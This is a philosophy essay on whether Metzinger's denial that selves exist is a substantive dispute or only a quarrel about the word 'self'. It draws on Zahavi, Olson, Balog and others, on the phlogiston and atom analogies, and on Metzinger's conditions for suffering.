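Most realists in this dispute don't believe in a soul with powers of its own. Taylor thinks a self is an animal that represents itself, and Zahavi thinks it is the first-personal character of experience. Neither claims that a self could exist alone or has an unchanging core, so both can accept nearly all of Metzinger's arguments against a self of that kind and still believe in selves.

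Zahavi made this complaint in *Being Someone*, his contribution to a 2005 journal symposium on Metzinger's book. He argued that Metzinger shows at most that there is no substance of a certain kind, and that many people who believe in selves never thought there was. In 2011 Zahavi made the same complaint about Albahari and Dreyfus, and advised sceptics to deny only "a special kind of self". He also doubted that the soul-like notion of the self was ever the standard one in philosophy, since Aristotle and Montaigne, for example, thought of the self differently.

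Albahari had a similar complaint about Zahavi: she thought his conception of the self was so thin that his position was very close to that of the people he was criticising. Zahavi says this puzzled him at first, but he came to see an obvious sense in which she was right. When two philosophers can each plausibly claim that the other really agrees with them, they may be disagreeing only about a word.

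### Whether a thinner self changes the subject

Metzinger's best reply is that he takes the idea of a substantial self from how people experience themselves, not from an old book. In the *Précis*, he says that people experience themselves as independent, indivisible and unchanging at the core, and that this experience gave our ancestors an evolutionary advantage even though nothing justifies it. If "self" means whatever people experience in this way, then anyone who uses the word for an animal or a feature of experience has changed the subject. Similarly, a man who mistook a curtain for a ghost can't save his story by deciding that "ghost" means a curtain.

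According to Balog, Nida-Rümelin holds that a way of thinking that left out the simple self wouldn't be about the self. She therefore means much the same thing by "self" as Metzinger does, but unlike him, she thinks selves exist.

This reply assumes that people experience themselves as substances. Millière doubts that they do, and Metzinger's own distrust of introspection makes it hard to establish. But even if they do, it doesn't follow that there are no selves. At sunset, we see the sun sink while the ground stays still, although the ground is turning. Astronomers corrected the description and kept the word "sunset". To show that "self" is like "ghost", a word for something that doesn't exist, rather than like "sunset", Metzinger needs more than the claim that experience gets the self wrong.

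Metzinger's wording could support either dropping the word "self" or redefining it. In the *Précis* he writes that theorists can safely eliminate the notion of a self, and then that what people have been calling the self is "a very special kind of representational content". By itself, the second statement sounds like an account of what selves are, just as saying that water is H₂O explains what water is without eliminating it. But he goes on to insist that nobody has or is a self, so he clearly intends elimination. Balog remarks that there is only "a thin line between elimination and reduction" here. She reads even Hume and the Buddhists as reductionists, who reject the simple self but accept that selves exist as bundles of connected experiences.

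### Phlogiston and atoms

Chemists have faced the same choice about their terms. In the eighteenth century, many believed burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. This fitted wood, which burns down to a little ash, but not metals, which gain weight when they turn to powder in a furnace. Antoine Lavoisier explained both by saying burning things combine with a gas from the air, which he named oxygen. Chemists found no substance that all burning things give off, and they stopped talking about phlogiston.

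The word "atom" comes from the Greek for "uncuttable", and in the early nineteenth century John Dalton still thought that nobody could divide an atom. In 1897 J. J. Thomson found evidence that atoms contain smaller particles, which we now call electrons. Scientists kept the word and gave up indivisibility, rather than conclude that there were no atoms, because atoms still did nearly everything else that chemists needed them to do. Each element had its own kind of atom, and atoms survived chemical reactions and combined in fixed numbers, such as two of hydrogen with one of oxygen in water.

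A term can refer to something real even if the theory behind it is badly wrong. Joseph Priestley believed in phlogiston, and he used the name "dephlogisticated air" for a gas in which candles burned unusually brightly. His theory was wrong, but the term referred to a real gas that he had made and breathed, which was oxygen. Chemists still preferred Lavoisier's name, since Priestley's would have gone on suggesting that phlogiston existed. Whether a word refers to something real is therefore a separate question from whether the word is worth keeping.

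Balog makes a similar suggestion about free will. Many people think they can act independently of everything that has happened in the universe. She thinks that if physics rules this out, it would be reasonable to replace the old notion with one that fits what we know, and she says we could do the same with the simple self.

The organism does most of what people expect a self to do, so in this respect "self" is like "atom". In his reply to Gallagher, Metzinger says science looks for the smallest set of assumptions about what exists that will serve its explanatory goals. This parsimony is a reason to do without souls, but it isn't a reason to stop calling the organism a self, because that name doesn't assume that anything besides the organism exists.

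Metzinger has a better case for dropping the word. If he is right about experience, many people will go on hearing "self" as the name of a simple, lasting thing inside them, however carefully philosophers redefine it, whereas people have no such trouble with "atom". That is a good practical reason to use another word. He reasons similarly in Metzinger and colleagues' 2018 interview, where he describes concepts as instruments that scientific communities use for a time and eventually discard. He was defending his relaxed attitude to the word "representation", but if the same applies to "self", dropping the word would be a decision about vocabulary, not a discovery that selves don't exist.

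### Olson's proposal

Olson (1998), in *There is No Problem of the Self*, recommends that all philosophers, including those who deny that selves exist, stop using the word "self". He argues that they don't agree on a definition of a self, its typical features, or even any examples of one.

Olson goes through eight accounts of the self. On one, a self is a simple substance. On another, it is an unconscious mechanism that unifies a person's consciousness and that a physiologist might study. On a third, it is whatever someone values most, in which case a person's self might be her brother, and some people's selves would be houses or pets. Olson thinks no single idea could lie behind all of these accounts.

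Olson accepts that a word can be legitimate even if nobody can define it. Philosophers disagree about what makes something mental, but they all accept that beliefs and dreams are mental and that earthquakes aren't. "Person" has hard cases, such as foetuses, but nobody doubts that Boris Yeltsin was a person or thinks that a bronze statue of him would be one. Olson can't find any such clear cases for "self".

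One remedy would be to add adjectives. Krueger mentions that the psychologist Ulric Neisser distinguished five types of self and Strawson twenty-one concepts of it. Krueger recommends that defenders of the thin self speak of "transient minimal phenomenal selves", which is clumsy but at least makes clear that such a self is short-lived. Olson answers that if these selves have only the word in common, calling them all selves is a pun. One might as well say that a single "problem of property" covers both who owns a field and what it is for two things to share a colour.

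Olson's best example of the harm the word "self" can do is Strawson's string of short-lived selves. In 1997 Strawson held that each self lasts only while a person's attention stays on one thing, which Olson takes to be typically two or three seconds. If Strawson is identical with his self, then a long series of selves wrote his article, and none of them wrote a whole sentence. Olson suspects that Strawson would never have reached such a conclusion if he had asked "What sort of thing am I?" Strawson could reply that "I" sometimes refers to a human being, who did write the article, and sometimes to a brief subject of experience. That would remove the absurdity, but he would have had to draw this distinction whether or not he used the word "self", and without the word the need for it would have been obvious sooner.

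Olson's argument is less effective against Metzinger, because Metzinger says what he means by a self. Olson agrees with him that if selves are unchanging, simple substances, there aren't any. He adds that the problem of the self would then be of little more than historical interest, which is close to Zahavi's complaint. But Swinburne and Nida-Rümelin still defend simple selves, so it is worth arguing that such selves don't exist.

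There is also more agreement than Olson allows. Balog says that defenders of the simple self and their reductionist opponents agree on the main characteristics of selves, which have unified experiences, are aware of themselves, make decisions, and give a human being value and dignity. That is the kind of list Olson was asking for. He could answer that it describes people, so philosophers might as well say "people", and it is hard to see what they would lose. But they haven't taken his advice, and Schmidt observes that the debate about selfhood has only grown since he gave it.

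Metzinger could fairly easily follow Olson's advice to drop the word "self". Olson doesn't mind it as a prefix, as in "self-taught", so Metzinger could keep "self-model", which means an organism's model of itself. He would have to give up "phenomenal self", but he could say "the experience of being someone" instead. He would miss the sentence "no such things as selves exist", because he would have to replace it with a list of the particular things he thinks don't exist.

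### Owners and promisers

Olson's proposal is also a test of whether the dispute is only about a word. If it is, the parties should have nothing left to disagree about once they stop using "self" and talk directly about what they wanted selves for. They wanted selves to own experiences, be responsible for actions, suffer, and be what people care about when they care about their future.

On Metzinger's account, the organism has the experiences, and they feel like its own because its brain has integrated them into its self-model. Taylor can accept this, so dropping the word "self" would end his disagreement with Metzinger. Zahavi and Swinburne would still disagree with Metzinger, because Zahavi holds that every experience is present to someone first-personally, even when the self-model breaks down, and Swinburne holds that the owner of experiences is a soul.

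Responsibility is easier for Metzinger to explain because he accepts that persons exist. Suppose the nurse forgot a patient's medicine on Monday and her manager reproaches her on Friday. The reproach is fair only if it is directed at whoever was on the ward on Monday, and it is useful only if she can understand it and do better. A living human being who can remember and weigh reasons meets both conditions. One of Strawson's brief selves doesn't, because the self that forgot the medicine stopped existing on Monday.

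Zahavi sees no reason to call the self that makes promises an illusion just because culture and language help to form it, though he doesn't rely on the thin self here either. Metzinger can agree and call this promise-making self a person. Hasker would also want a power to make choices that earlier events don't determine. But that disagreement is about what kind of freedom responsibility requires, and people who never mention selves disagree about this too.

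### Caring about tomorrow

The nurse is dreading a dentist's appointment tomorrow. Nida-Rümelin thinks that such concern for one's own future is pointless unless the simple view is true, and she thinks the same about love. A woman who meets a friend after many years sees the friend as the very person she used to know. In Nida-Rümelin's view, this perception involves an identity that doesn't consist in memories or a continuing body. If there is no such identity, most of what we value in life depends on an illusion.

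Other philosophers have had similar worries. Henry Sidgwick asked why one part of a series of feelings should be more concerned about another part of the same series than about any other series. Swinburne wrote that continuity of experience "has no value" in itself. Parfit used the name "Extreme Claim" for the conclusion that reductionists have no reason to care specially about their own futures. His Moderate Claim, which Balog defends, is that memories and other psychological connections do provide such a reason.

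She points out that even if life without simple selves would be bleak, that wouldn't be evidence that they exist. People also don't have to believe in them to care, since Buddhists reject the simple self and go on caring about each other. This shows that people can keep caring after giving up the belief, but not yet that their concern is reasonable, because evolution could have made people care about their futures whether or not they had a reason to.

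Balog therefore asks what a simple self would add. She says that if you became an elephant tomorrow, with the same simple self but no memory of your life and nothing like a human mind, she wouldn't have the same reason to care about you as before. Surviving death also wouldn't console her if she lost all her memories, but she would be happy to know that somebody would carry her memories and continue her explorations.

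The elephant is a good counterexample to the view that a simple self is *enough* to justify concern. Nida-Rümelin could still say that a simple self is necessary, and that memories matter only when they belong to the same one. Balog may also give memory too much importance. In 1970 Bernard Williams asked his readers to imagine that someone was going to torture them but would erase their memories first. Most people don't find this reassuring. A dualist might say they are right to be afraid because their souls will still be there, but the fear makes just as much sense if people are organisms, since their bodies and nerves will be there too.

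Metzinger's theory lets him say the same about the nurse. The organism dreading the appointment will be in the dentist's chair tomorrow, its brain will be running a self-model, and the pain will feel like hers. That gives her a reason to ask for an injection. Sidgwick would ask why the pain should matter more to her than a stranger's toothache. She can answer "because it will happen to me", and she would have no better answer if she had a soul. The woman who meets her old friend isn't under much of an illusion either, since she is looking at the same living human being, who remembers the same summers. At most she is wrong to suppose that something simple underlies all this.

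The two sides would still disagree about whether Alexandra survives the division of her brain, even if everyone stopped using the word "self". Balog also allows that reductionists may lose something, since belief in a simple self may help some people find life meaningful.

### What it takes to suffer

In Metzinger and colleagues' interview, Metzinger gives four conditions that he thinks anything must meet in order to suffer:

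1. Consciousness: it has a conscious model of reality.
2. A self-model: it has a model of itself.
3. Negative value: it can represent states as bad for it, for instance by registering that it is losing control of itself.
4. Transparency: it can't recognise these representations as representations, so it identifies with the bad states.

At the dentist's, a general anaesthetic would stop the nurse from suffering by making her unconscious. If she were conscious but had no self-model, Metzinger thinks, she wouldn't experience the pain as *hers*. If nothing seemed bad to her, nothing would bother her. Transparency, which he calls "Mother Nature's most evil trick", keeps her from experiencing the pain as merely part of a model.

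None of the four conditions mentions a self, so an organism without a soul or an unchanging core can meet all of them. But Metzinger says nobody knows whether they are sufficient, so they don't prove that suffering is possible without a self. Swinburne could add a soul as a fifth condition. Metzinger would then have to repeat the argument from parsimony, that nothing about the nurse's pain gives us a reason to add one.

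Metzinger applies the conditions to animals and artificial systems, and says we should err on the side of caution with both. He has called for a moratorium on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or risks doing so.

Metzinger's claim that suffering requires a conscious self-model is awkward for his views about selfless experience. Pollan was terrified when the drug had "blasted" his "I" to confetti. If Pollan had no conscious self-model at that moment, then by Metzinger's conditions he wasn't suffering, which is hard to believe. Metzinger could drop the condition and say that an experience can be terrible without including any sense of whose it is. Or he could say that some of Pollan's self-model survived, as he suspects is true of most people who remember such experiences. But then he couldn't use Pollan's report as evidence that consciousness can occur without a sense of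 self.
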